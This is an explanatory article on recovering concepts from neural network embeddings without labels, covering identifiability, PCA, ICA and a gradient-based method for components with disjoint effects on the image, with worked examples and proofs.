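# Recovering dependent concepts from neural network embeddings without labels: disjoint and independent mechanisms

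## Finding concepts in a trained model without labels

Concept discovery is part of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. An image classifier first turns each picture into a list of numbers. Researchers search the space of these lists for directions that stand for something a person would recognise, such as colour, shape or darkness, and can use them to explain a single decision in ordinary words. Some methods learn the directions from examples that people have labelled by hand. Other methods search without labels, because labels cost money and nobody knows which concepts a model will use before examining it. It is difficult to know when such a search returns the factors behind the data and when it returns a blend of them.

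Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, start from a real mistake by ResNet50, a common image classifier that comes pretrained with the PyTorch software library. It classified a traffic light at night as a jack-o-lantern. To explain the error, they treated the neurons of the network's last layer as concepts, attached a verbal description to each, and listed the top concepts for both classes. The top concept for jack-o-lantern was described as "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires" and had a weight of 0.24 towards jack-o-lantern and 0.15 towards traffic light. But when they looked at the images, they found that this concept activates for very dark pictures. Most jack-o-lantern photographs have a dark background, so the network had linked the class with darkness, and the street at night was dark enough to activate the concept.

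If the explanation had instead contained one concept that blended "dark" with "pumpkin", a developer would probably have concluded that the network had found something round and orange in the signal lamp, and might have collected more pictures of lamps. The blended concept would have hidden the fault, which lies in the backgrounds of the pumpkin photographs. Even the real explanation nearly misled its readers, because its words referred to fire and only the images showed the darkness.

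### The setup and the goal

The theory assumes that an unknown process g generates each image from K numbers, the *components*, such as the colour of a wall, or the wingspan and beak length of a bird. The components form a vector z, and the image is x = g(z), which has far more pixels than there are components. The *encoder* f is the part of the trained model that maps the image to a vector e = f(x), called the *embedding*. The theory applies whether f comes from a classifier or from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it.

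The term *component* always refers to a true factor behind the data. A discovery method returns *concept directions*, which are vectors in the embedding space. Projecting an image's embedding e onto a concept direction gives that concept's score for the image. A method that returns K directions stacks them as the rows of a matrix M, so the product Me contains all K scores.

Recovering the directions requires that they exist, so Leemann and colleagues assume that the encoder stores the components linearly, as e = Dz, where D is an unknown, invertible K × K matrix. Column k of D is the direction in which the embedding moves when component k rises by one unit. Because D is invertible, the embedding keeps all the information about the components.

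The goal is then Me = PSz for every possible z. S is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, so each score can be any nonzero multiple of its component. The multiple can be negative, so a score that measures brightness successfully recovers a "darkness" component. P is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column, so the scores can appear in any order. Each score must depend on only one component.

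No method can determine the scale or order of the components. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains that multiplying a column of the mixing matrix by some factor and dividing the matching component by the same factor leaves their product unchanged. Reordering the columns and components together also leaves the product unchanged.

Components are *identifiable* if every solution that meets a method's criterion equals the true components up to order and scale. The term comes from statistics, where Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of the observed data. Their example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ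 and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a deviation of 1 gives exactly the same coin as a mean of 2 with a deviation of 2. More data or a better algorithm cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity, because it comes from the model.

Leemann and colleagues treat identifiability as a minimum requirement. They argue that if a method cannot recover known components, there is no reason to trust it to recover unknown ones.

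### A two-concept example

Suppose an embedding has two components, z₁ for "pumpkin" and z₂ for "darkness", and D has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The embedding's coordinates are then e₁ = z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₂. The second coordinate depends only on darkness. The first depends on both components, but an observer who tests it on pumpkins in daylight could easily label it "pumpkin".

| Scene | z₁ (pumpkin) | z₂ (darkness) | e₁ | e₂ | e₁ − e₂ |
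|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumpkin by day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Street at night | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pumpkin at night | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

e₁ equals 1 for both the night street and a pumpkin by day. The matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) separates the components, because its first score is e₁ − e₂ = z₁ and its second is e₂ = z₂. A matrix with rows (0, 3) and (−1, 1) also works. It returns 3z₂ and −z₁, which are the same two components in a different order and on a different scale.

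Suppose the classifier's score for jack-o-lantern is e₁. For the night street, that score is 1. Someone who interprets e₁ as "pumpkin" will attribute the whole score to a pumpkin. After the repair, the pumpkin contributes 0 and the darkness contributes 1. Both attributions add up to the classifier's output, so checking the sum does not reveal which one is wrong.

In the example, a pumpkin moves the embedding along (1, 0), but the direction that detects the pumpkin is (1, −1), because it has to cancel the contribution from darkness. The correct direction for detecting one concept therefore depends on how the encoder stores the others, so a method cannot in general recover one concept correctly while ignoring the rest.

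Researchers can measure D directly in a laboratory setting. Leemann and colleagues did so for an autoencoder they had trained on Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered geometric bodies, after resampling it to correlate floor colour with background colour. They changed one component at a time, encoded the new images and recorded which way the embedding moved. The two correlated colours were heavily mixed in the model's own coordinates, much as in the toy example. This was the best-scoring of five training runs, so it shows that such linear mixing can occur but is little evidence of how often it does. The measurement also needs control over the components, which nobody has for ordinary photographs.

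### Why embeddings alone cannot decide

Without such control, all that a method has is a collection of embeddings. Let A be any invertible K × K matrix. Then

e = Dz = (DA⁻¹)(Az).

Both sides of the equation are a matrix times a vector of components. If z with storage matrix D explains the embeddings, then Az with storage matrix DA⁻¹ explains them exactly as well. With A = D, the raw coordinates of the embedding count as the components. In the toy example, the components would then be "pumpkin plus darkness" and "darkness", and every embedding would be consistent with that description.

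With six components, the number in Shapes3D, A has 36 free entries. Six of them correspond to harmless changes of scale, and assumptions have to determine the other 30.

The problem affects tools in current use, such as sparse autoencoders, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. These networks rewrite embeddings as combinations of a few active directions from a large dictionary. The same sparse autoencoder, trained twice on the same data from different random starting points, can return very different concepts. Anyone who then steers a model by turning one concept up or down will change the network differently depending on the training run.

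### The impossibility results

Assuming that the model stores concepts linearly is already a strong restriction. Without this assumption, the ambiguity grows from all invertible matrices to all invertible functions, and statisticians have known for decades that even independence between the components does not resolve it.

Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Given two related quantities, such as height and weight, one can keep height and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so the new variable is independent of height. The same construction works starting from height plus half of weight, or from any other smooth function of the two. There are therefore infinitely many independent pairs, and independence cannot identify the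 true one.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended this in 1999 to any number of variables. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes their procedure as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes vectors perpendicular one at a time. Each step replaces the next variable with its conditional percentile given all the variables already built, so the result is uniform and independent of them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the outputs are independent even if the original sources were not. Finding independent factors with a nonlinear method therefore doesn't show whether the true factors are independent.

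Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought the result to deep learning, where "disentangled" describes a representation that keeps each component in its own coordinate. Their theorem states that, for two or more independent components, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input. One can build such a map by converting each component to a standard Gaussian through its percentiles, applying a rotation, which leaves the joint Gaussian distribution unchanged, and converting back. The original and mixed components then generate exactly the same distribution of images. A method trained only on images cannot distinguish between them, so any representation it returns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

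So no unsupervised method can work for every generative process. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that works for processes with some particular structure, and Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions could exploit, provided that researchers state those assumptions. The proof also covers only independent components, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. In their experiments, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and found that the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They saw no way to pick out the good models without labels.

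*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that sources can be recovered from nonlinear mixtures without labels or other side information, given assumptions on the mixing process. It still assumes that the sources are independent.

### How far linear storage holds

The assumption e = Dz removes much of the ambiguity, so it matters a lot whether real encoders satisfy it. The same assumption is common in work on language models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) writes it as f(g(c)) = Ac, where c denotes the concepts, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) offers an identifiability theorem in support of it.

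The evidence that networks represent concepts linearly is mixed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude that the question has no general answer and makes sense only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their cases is a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers first trained linear classifiers to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone, and these reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the classifiers instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had stored the information linearly, but by player rather than by colour.

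Other features cannot be represented by a single direction. GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, two language models, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some models store the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. A method that can only return directions would report fragments of the circle as if they were concepts. For image classifiers, the survey cites a test in which linear decoders predicted attributes such as object size and position from late layers of ResNet-50 significantly better than chance. This finding is much weaker than e = Dz, which requires the encoder to store all the components linearly, at once and with nothing left over. Leemann and colleagues relax this requirement slightly, because explaining one decision requires linear storage only in the neighbourhood of that input.

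### Dependence is the ordinary case

Two components are dependent when knowing one changes what to expect of the other. Correlation is dependence that follows a straight-line trend. Leemann and colleagues give as examples height and weight, and the wing and head colours of birds. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble and colleagues use the example of foot length and body height, and say that independent variation is "rarely the case in real-world settings".

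Two concepts can be dependent and still be distinct. A person can gain weight without growing taller, and a painter can recolour a bird's wing without changing its head. A model may also respond to only one of two dependent concepts, and an explanation should show this.

The network made its mistake with the traffic light because darkness and jack-o-lanterns are dependent concepts, which occur together in the training photographs. Spurious correlations like this are among the main things people hope to catch with explanations, but when they are present, a discovery method that needs independent concepts loses its guarantee.

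### Two places to put an assumption

Squires and Ravikumar give a general account of which assumptions could make recovery possible. In their account, the concepts follow some distribution, and a mixing process turns them into the observed embeddings. Applying an invertible map to the true concepts and adjusting the mixing process to compensate gives another explanation of the same embeddings. The assumptions rule out this alternative unless they permit both its concept distribution and its mixing process. Their theorem states that, under some technical conditions, recovery succeeds when the only maps not ruled out are harmless ones, such as reordering and rescaling the concepts. Assuming only that the mixing is linear does not rule out any invertible matrix.

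Researchers can therefore add assumptions about how the components are distributed. Principal component analysis assumes that the components' scores are uncorrelated, and independent component analysis assumes that they are independent. If the true components are dependent, however, a method that enforces independence cannot recover them.

The alternative is to assume something about how the components shape the image. Such assumptions can be expressed with the *Jacobian* of the process g, a table of partial derivatives with one row per pixel and one column per component. Column k records how much each pixel changes when component k changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, a four-pixel image of a bird might have two pixels for the wing and two for the head, with wing brightness z₁ and head brightness z₂ as components. The columns are then (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so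 the two components affect separate parts of the image. If the components are scrambled as in the pumpkin example, into z₁ + z₂ and z₂, raising the second while holding the first fixed brightens the head and darkens the wing. Its column is therefore (−1, −1, 1, 1), and it affects the whole image.

This difference does not depend on how often bright wings and bright heads occur together, so Leemann and colleagues use the image-forming process to find dependent concepts. The assumption is restrictive, though. Darkness changes nearly every pixel of a photograph, including those that show the pumpkin, so the example that motivates their work does not fit the pattern of the four-pixel bird.

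## Recovery from statistics: principal and independent component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) find concept directions using only the distribution of the embeddings, without labels or further access to the encoder. Leemann and colleagues adapted the classical identifiability theorems for both methods to concept discovery.

### Principal component analysis

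PCA starts by subtracting the average embedding, so that every coordinate has a mean of zero. It then computes the covariance matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of eᵢ times eⱼ. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of C are the directions that C stretches without turning, and they can be chosen perpendicular to each other because C is symmetric. PCA scales each eigenvector to length 1 and stacks them as the rows of M. The scores Me have the covariance matrix MCMᵀ, which is diagonal, so no two scores are correlated.

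The PCA theorem assumes that the components are uncorrelated, that their variances are nonzero and all different, and that D is orthonormal, which means that the encoder stores the components along perpendicular directions of length 1. Under these conditions, if an orthonormal M produces uncorrelated scores, these scores equal the components up to order and sign.

To prove this, let Q = MD, so that the scores are Qz. Q is orthonormal because M and D are. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of the components' variances, the scores have the covariance matrix QΛQᵀ, which is also diagonal. Leemann and colleagues prove a lemma that if the entries of Λ are all different, an orthonormal Q makes QΛQᵀ diagonal only if Q is a signed permutation, meaning a permutation matrix in which any of the ones may be replaced by −1.

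To see why, let r be row i of Q, written as a column, and let u be the i-th unit vector. Let λ be entry i of the new diagonal matrix. Then QΛQᵀu = λu. Since Qᵀu = r, this means QΛr = λu. Multiplying both sides by Qᵀ gives Λr = λr, so r is an eigenvector of Λ. When the entries of a diagonal matrix are all different, its only eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes. Each row of Q is therefore a coordinate axis, possibly with its sign reversed.

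For example, if two components have variances 4 and 1, rotating them by an angle θ gives their scores a covariance of size 3 sin θ cos θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. The factor 3 is the difference between the variances. If both variances were 1, the covariance would be zero at every angle, and PCA could not determine the rotation.

The earlier pumpkin example breaks the condition on storage, because a pumpkin moves the embedding along (1, 0) and darkness moves it along (1, 1), and these directions are 45 degrees apart. If both components vary on a continuous scale and are uncorrelated, with variances of 3 and 2, the covariance matrix of the embeddings has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), and its eigenvectors lie along (2, 1) and (1, −2). Up to scale, PCA returns 2z₁ + 3z₂ and z₁ − z₂. These scores are uncorrelated, but both mix pumpkin with darkness. Leemann and colleagues think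 that orthogonal storage is rather unlikely in practice, even when the components are uncorrelated.

### Independent component analysis

ICA removes the condition on storage but requires a stronger condition on the components. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the method with an example of two people talking at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each person. ICA can recover the voices from the recordings even when the weights are unknown, provided that the voices are independent. In concept discovery, the coordinates of the embedding correspond to the microphones, and the components correspond to the voices.

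Independence is stronger than a lack of correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. Their correlation is zero, yet whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. Two variables are independent only if their joint density is the product of their separate densities, which rules out any such pattern. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, describes ICA as an extension of PCA, because PCA can impose independence only up to second order, meaning variances and covariances.

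The usual algorithm has two stages. The first *whitens* the embeddings, which means transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. One way is to run PCA and divide each score by its standard deviation. If the components are uncorrelated and we scale them to unit variance, the whitened embeddings differ from them only by a rotation and possibly a reflection. With six components, the covariance matrix supplies 21 of the 36 numbers needed to fix D, which leaves 15 unknown angles.

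The algorithm then looks for the rotation that makes the scores independent. FastICA, the most common implementation, does this by making each score as non-Gaussian as possible. Hyvärinen and Oja justify this with the central limit theorem. A mixture is a sum of independent components, and such a sum usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian than the components themselves.

Kurtosis is one measure of how far a score's distribution is from Gaussian. For a score y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. A component spread evenly over an interval has a kurtosis of −1.2. An equal mix of two such components has a kurtosis of −0.6, and other mixes of the two fall in between, so kurtosis is farthest from zero at the pure components. FastICA repeatedly adjusts its directions to increase a measure of non-Gaussianity, keeping them perpendicular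 in the whitened space, until they stop changing.

*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) points out that ICA's results differ slightly between runs because its search starts from random directions. ICA also returns as many directions as the user requests, up to the dimension of the data. If the user requests more than the data have components, some of the directions contain only noise.

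### Comon's theorem

The theorem requires the components to be independent, with nonzero variances, and at most one of them may be Gaussian. D can be any invertible matrix. Under these conditions, if a matrix M produces independent scores, then Me = PSz, which is the goal of concept discovery. The result is usually named after Comon, although Hyvärinen and colleagues note that Darmois and Skitovich had proved it in the 1950s. It also follows from the general theorem of Squires and Ravikumar.

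Hyvärinen and colleagues give a proof for smooth densities that uses the same fact about rotations as the PCA proof. After whitening, the scores are y = Qz, where Q is orthogonal. If the scores are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of separate functions, one for each score, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. Calculated from the components, the same matrix is QHQᵀ, where H is diagonal and its kth diagonal entry is the second derivative of the log-density of component k. So Q again turns one diagonal matrix into another.

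The second derivative of a log-density is constant only for a Gaussian. For any other density it varies, so there is a point where all the entries of H differ, and at that point Q must be a signed permutation. One component can be Gaussian, because we can still choose a point where the other entries differ from its constant one. The differences between entries come from the variances of the components in PCA and from the shapes of their distributions in ICA.

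### Why two Gaussian components defeat it

For a Gaussian component with unit variance, the second derivative of the log-density is −1 everywhere. Two Gaussian components therefore always have equal entries in H, and Q can rotate the pair freely. ICA can still separate any non-Gaussian components from them.

The density itself shows the same thing. Two independent Gaussians with unit variance have the joint density

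p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the pair is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. For example, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with unit variance. If z₁ is the size of an object and z₂ is its brightness, nothing in the embeddings distinguishes this pair from "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness".

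PCA can separate two Gaussians if their variances differ and the encoder stores them orthogonally. ICA whitens the data, which removes the information in the variances, so it can use only the shapes of the distributions. This limits ICA on popular generative models because, as Leemann and colleagues point out, many of them have Gaussian embeddings.

### What happens when components are dependent

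Suppose an encoder stores a person's height z₁ and weight z₂ as its two coordinates, so that D is the identity matrix and e = z. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The concept directions are already correct, so a good method should leave them unchanged.

The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. PCA therefore replaces height and weight with their sum and difference. The sum has a correlation of 0.95 with both height and weight, so someone who looked at the people with the highest sums could plausibly name it "height" or "weight".

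ICA fails for a more general reason. It whitens the scores, which makes them uncorrelated, and then rotates them, which keeps them uncorrelated. The true pair has a correlation of 0.8, and reordering or rescaling the two components cannot remove it, so ICA cannot recover the pair. The same is true of any method that requires independent scores, since independent scores are always uncorrelated.

The last row of the table shows the uncorrelated pair with the highest possible average correlation with the true components.

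| Pair of scores | First score | Second score | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True components | z₁ | z₂ | 0.8 |
| PCA | 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ | 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂ | 0 |
| Closest uncorrelated pair | 1.49z₁ − 0.75z₂ | −0.75z₁ + 1.49z₂ | 0 |

In the closest pair, each score has a correlation of 0.89 with its own component. But if someone gains weight without growing taller, the "height" score falls by half as much as it would rise for an equal gain in height. In an explanation built on this score, part of the effect of weight would appear as an effect of height. ICA is not guaranteed to find even this pair, because it selects the rotation based on the shapes of the distributions.

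The error depends on the strength of the dependence. At a correlation of 0.1, the first score of the closest pair is 1.00z₁ − 0.05z₂, which is almost z₁ alone. PCA does worse when the variances are equal, because it returns the sum and the difference of z₁ and z₂ at any nonzero correlation. If the variances are 4 and 1, a correlation of 0.1 turns PCA's directions by about 4 degrees, and a correlation of 0.8 by about 23 degrees.

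The error cannot always be detected from the outputs. If height and weight are jointly Gaussian, their sum and difference are exactly independent, so the wrong answer would pass a test for independence. If they are not Gaussian, some measurable dependence may remain after ICA.

### The case for the statistical route

PCA and ICA need only embeddings, not the encoder's gradients, so they also work on embeddings from proprietary models that outsiders cannot inspect. They assume nothing about how an image forms, so they apply equally to text or sound.

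These methods also need relatively little data and computing power. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, fitted ICA to each layer of three language models with one million activations per layer. For comparison, they cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Each of its autoencoders needed 4 to 16 billion training tokens, and the whole project used more than 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Sparse autoencoders provide far larger dictionaries, however, because ICA cannot return more directions than the embedding has dimensions.

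When the components are independent, Comon's theorem allows the encoder to store them in any invertible linear arrangement, and their distributions need not be known in advance. Training pulls a classifier's embeddings into clusters, which suit ICA in that they are far from Gaussian. In one of Leemann and colleagues' experiments, ICA was the best method on a classifier as long as the components were uncorrelated. They recommend ICA when there is evidence that the components are independent. Hyvärinen and Oja add that independence need not hold exactly in practice, which agrees with the small error at a correlation of 0.1.

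However, this evidence has to come from outside the embeddings. A researcher who renders images and samples each component separately knows that the components are independent, but someone who studies a model trained on ordinary photographs usually does not know whether they are.

### Recent uses on language and vision models

Researchers still use both methods on current models, and the methods treat dependence differently. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies PCA to vectors that represent the roles a language model can play. The direction with the largest variance roughly measures how similar a role is to the model's default assistant persona. The researchers checked this by subtracting the average role vector from the average activation of the default assistant. In the middle layer of each of three models, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the PCA direction, where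 1 would mean the same direction. They recommend the subtraction for other models, because the leading PCA direction might measure something else. Unlike PCA, the subtraction requires labels that identify which responses come from the assistant.

Other researchers adopt ICA's independence assumption along with the method. Neuroscientists use ICA to find brain regions that are active together, and *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it in the same way to a language model's neurons. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses such groups to shrink a model, and *FNF* (2026) uses them to decide whether two models belong to the same family. Both describe the signals as linear mixtures of statistically independent sources. Comparing models is a less demanding use of ICA than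 explaining them, because the groups only need to match between related models and do not have to be the true components.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) state their assumptions in full in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. They decompose the embeddings of CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space, with a method closely related to PCA. They then apply a Varimax rotation, which pushes each score towards either zero or a large value. Their theorem guarantees the correct rotation if the concept scores are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their statistical model also uses orthogonal concept directions, so it combines PCA's storage condition with ICA's independence condition.

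Another test checks whether the embeddings have a preferred rotation. It applies a different random rotation to each embedding and measures whether the statistics of the collection change. They changed clearly for photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, but not for images of pure noise, where the p-values for the two statistics were 0.62 and 0.81. The test can therefore detect the rotational symmetry that makes ICA fail on Gaussian data, but it cannot confirm that concepts are independent, because dependent concepts can break the symmetry too.

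Zhao and colleagues then removed background concepts from a dataset known for a spurious correlation between background and class, and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 22.6 per cent. The theorem does not cover this case, because the background and the class are dependent. The result is evidence that the directions were useful there, but it does not show whether they were pure.

Liu and Han give a different reason for using ICA. They argue that an interpretable direction should respond strongly to a few contexts and weakly to the rest, which makes its scores non-Gaussian. This argument does not require concepts to be independent, but the algorithm still whitens the activations, which forces the scores of any two directions to be uncorrelated. The directions they found in GPT-2 Small include ones for finance, business and investment, topics that probably occur together in ordinary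 text. They do not list dependent concepts among the limitations of their method.

They also had to modify the procedure, because FastICA met the usual stopping rule in only 2 of 12 layers on raw activations from GPT-2 Small. They scaled every activation to length 1 and accepted a layer once about 95 per cent of the directions had settled, which raised the number of accepted layers to 10. Scaling divides each activation by its own length, which depends on all its components, so even if linear storage held exactly before scaling, it generally would not hold exactly afterwards.

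Annotators examined 150 randomly chosen directions from the three models. They found a usable label for 142 and were highly confident about 127 of these. A second annotator tested the 127 labels with new prompts, some that should activate the direction and some that should not. The results fully supported 121 labels and partially supported the other 6. For example, a direction labelled "after" responded strongly to "The puppy ran after the ball" and hardly at all when "through" replaced "after". This is good evidence that people can interpret the directions, but weaker evidence that each one matches a single component, since a direction that mixes two related topics could also pass such a test if the prompts contain both or neither. The quality of the labels may also vary with the data. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) explained ICA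 directions in text embeddings by their highest- and lowest-scoring words, and on some datasets these words formed no clear category.

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence that remains between directions after ICA. They applied FastICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings and, for each pair of directions, averaged the product of the squared scores. This average is 1 when the scores are independent. It was 1.93 for a direction about dishes and one about beer, which means that words with a large score on one tend to have a large score on the other. It was 0.99 for the dishes direction and one with words such as "statesman" and "astronomer".

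They then asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two directions was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the direction most dependent on the third in 69 per cent of comparisons and a weakly dependent one in 27 per cent. The remaining dependence thus follows the meaning of the words. It also suggests that these embeddings are not the linear mixtures of independent components that Comon's theorem requires. If they were, ICA should have found scores with values close to 1 throughout.

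ICA directions can nevertheless be consistent. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) reports that separate ICA runs on word embeddings in seven languages produced largely the same directions, and that these directions matched better across languages than those from PCA. They are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a random start. But words for food and drink probably occur together in all seven languages, and whitening would then distort the food and drink directions in the same way each time.

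## Recovery from disjoint effects on the image

Leemann and colleagues use the encoder's gradients to find which pixels each component changes, rather than forcing the scores to be uncorrelated as PCA and ICA do.

### The disjointness condition

Column k of the Jacobian J_g contains the effect of component k on every pixel. The image-generating process has *disjoint mechanisms* (DMA) if, at every z, each pixel has a nonzero entry in at most one column. Equivalently, |J_g|ᵀ|J_g| is diagonal at every z, where |J_g| contains the absolute values of the entries of J_g. For j ≠ k, the entry in row j and column k of this product is the sum, over all pixels, of the size of component j's effect times the size of component k's effect. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if the two components affect different pixels.

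The colours of the wall and the floor in Shapes3D fit the condition because they change separate parts of the picture. An object's size and shape do not, because both move its outline and so change many of the same pixels.

The affected pixels may differ from image to image. Leemann and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, FourBars, in which three bars change between black and white and a fourth moves up and down. Moving the fourth bar a little changes only the pixels at its edges. Those edges lie elsewhere in other images, but this doesn't violate the condition, which compares effects within one image.

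The definition does not depend on the distribution of z. The wall and floor could have matching colours in 99 per cent of the images, as long as one can be changed while the other stays fixed. Otherwise the partial derivatives in J_g would have no meaning.

### From the generator to the encoder

Nobody knows J_g for ordinary photographs, but researchers have the encoder, and standard software can compute its Jacobian J_f for any image. J_f has one row per embedding coordinate and one column per pixel, so each row shows how one coordinate responds to small changes in the pixels.

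To connect the two Jacobians, Leemann and colleagues assume a *faithful encoder*. Such an encoder stores the components linearly, as e = Dz with an invertible D, and does not respond to input changes that no component could cause (formally, small changes perpendicular to every column of J_g).

These demands determine J_f completely. Since f(g(z)) = Dz for every z, the chain rule gives J_f J_g = D. The second demand makes each row of J_f a combination of the columns of J_g, because any perpendicular part of a row would be a response to a perpendicular change. So J_f = BJ_gᵀ for some K × K matrix B. Substituting this into J_f J_g = D gives B = D(J_gᵀJ_g)⁻¹, and therefore

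J_f = D(J_gᵀJ_g)⁻¹J_gᵀ = DJ_g⁺.

J_g⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J_g, which does the work of an inverse for a matrix that is not square.

When the effects are disjoint, J_gᵀJ_g is diagonal, with their squared lengths as its diagonal entries. Row k of J_g⁺ is then the effect of component k divided by its squared length, so the rows of J_g⁺ are also disjoint. D mixes these rows to give the encoder's gradients, and the same matrix mixes the components in the embedding, so a matrix M that unmixes the gradients also unmixes the embedding.

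Leemann and colleagues call their version of this step the transfer lemma. They state it for any generator, but their proof relies on the columns of J_g being perpendicular. Effects that share no pixels are always perpendicular, so this gap in the proof does not affect the theorem below.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that g has disjoint mechanisms, that f is faithful to g, and that M is an invertible matrix for which the rows of MJ_f are disjoint at one point z. Then Me = PSz, which is the goal of concept discovery. The result holds even if the components are correlated, Gaussian or both.

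For the proof, let E = MD. The scores are then Me = Ez, and MJ_f = EJ_g⁺. At a pixel that component k controls, only row k of J_g⁺ is nonzero, so the entry of MJ_f in row i is E_ik times a nonzero number. If column k of E had two nonzero entries, two rows of MJ_f would be nonzero at that pixel, which contradicts the assumption. Each column of E therefore has at most one nonzero entry. E is invertible because M and D are, so every row and column has at least one nonzero entry. E then has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column, which makes it a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

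The argument requires every component to control at least one pixel at the chosen point. Linear storage guarantees this, because if a component changed no pixel, its column in J_g would be zero and J_f J_g could not be invertible. Linear storage fails when a ball is hidden behind a box, because no encoder can read the ball's colour from the image.

One point is enough because D is the same everywhere and a single image has thousands of pixels, each of which carries information about how D mixes the components. PCA and ICA get only one embedding from each image, and they need many images to estimate a distribution.

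### A closed-form solution

If the conditions hold exactly, one can find M without a search by selecting K pixels whose columns in J_f are linearly independent, putting these columns into a K × K matrix and inverting it.

Suppose a picture of a bird has four pixels, and wing brightness z₁ has the effect (1, 2, 0, 0) on them while head brightness z₂ has the effect (0, 0, 3, 1). Let D have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), as in the pumpkin example. The squared lengths of the effects are 5 and 10, and dividing each effect by its squared length gives the rows of J_g⁺, which are (0.2, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1). Multiplying J_g⁺ on the left by D gives the encoder's Jacobian, shown in the first two rows of the table.

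| | Pixel 1 (wing) | Pixel 2 (wing) | Pixel 3 (head) | Pixel 4 (head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J_f, first row | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| J_f, second row | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| MJ_f, first row | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MJ_f, second row | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Pixels 1 and 3 have the columns (0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0.3). Inverting the matrix with these columns gives M, whose rows are (5, −5) and (0, 3.33). The rows of MD are (5, 0) and (0, 3.33), so the scores are 5z₁ and 3.33z₂. Computing M did not use D, the effects or any embeddings.

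Pixels 1 and 2 would not have worked, because both belong to the wing and their columns are therefore parallel. Each pixel's column is a multiple of the storage direction of the component that controls it. If we plot each pixel's column as a point in the embedding space, the points fall on K lines through the origin, one along each column of D. If the points from a real encoder did not fall on such lines, that would be evidence that the assumptions fail.

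### The loss and the algorithm

Real gradients are noisy, and the closed form uses only K pixels of one image. For practical use, Leemann and colleagues minimise a loss over many images:

L(M) = average over x of ‖UUᵀ − I‖²,

where U is |MJ_f(x)| with every row scaled to length 1, and the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries.

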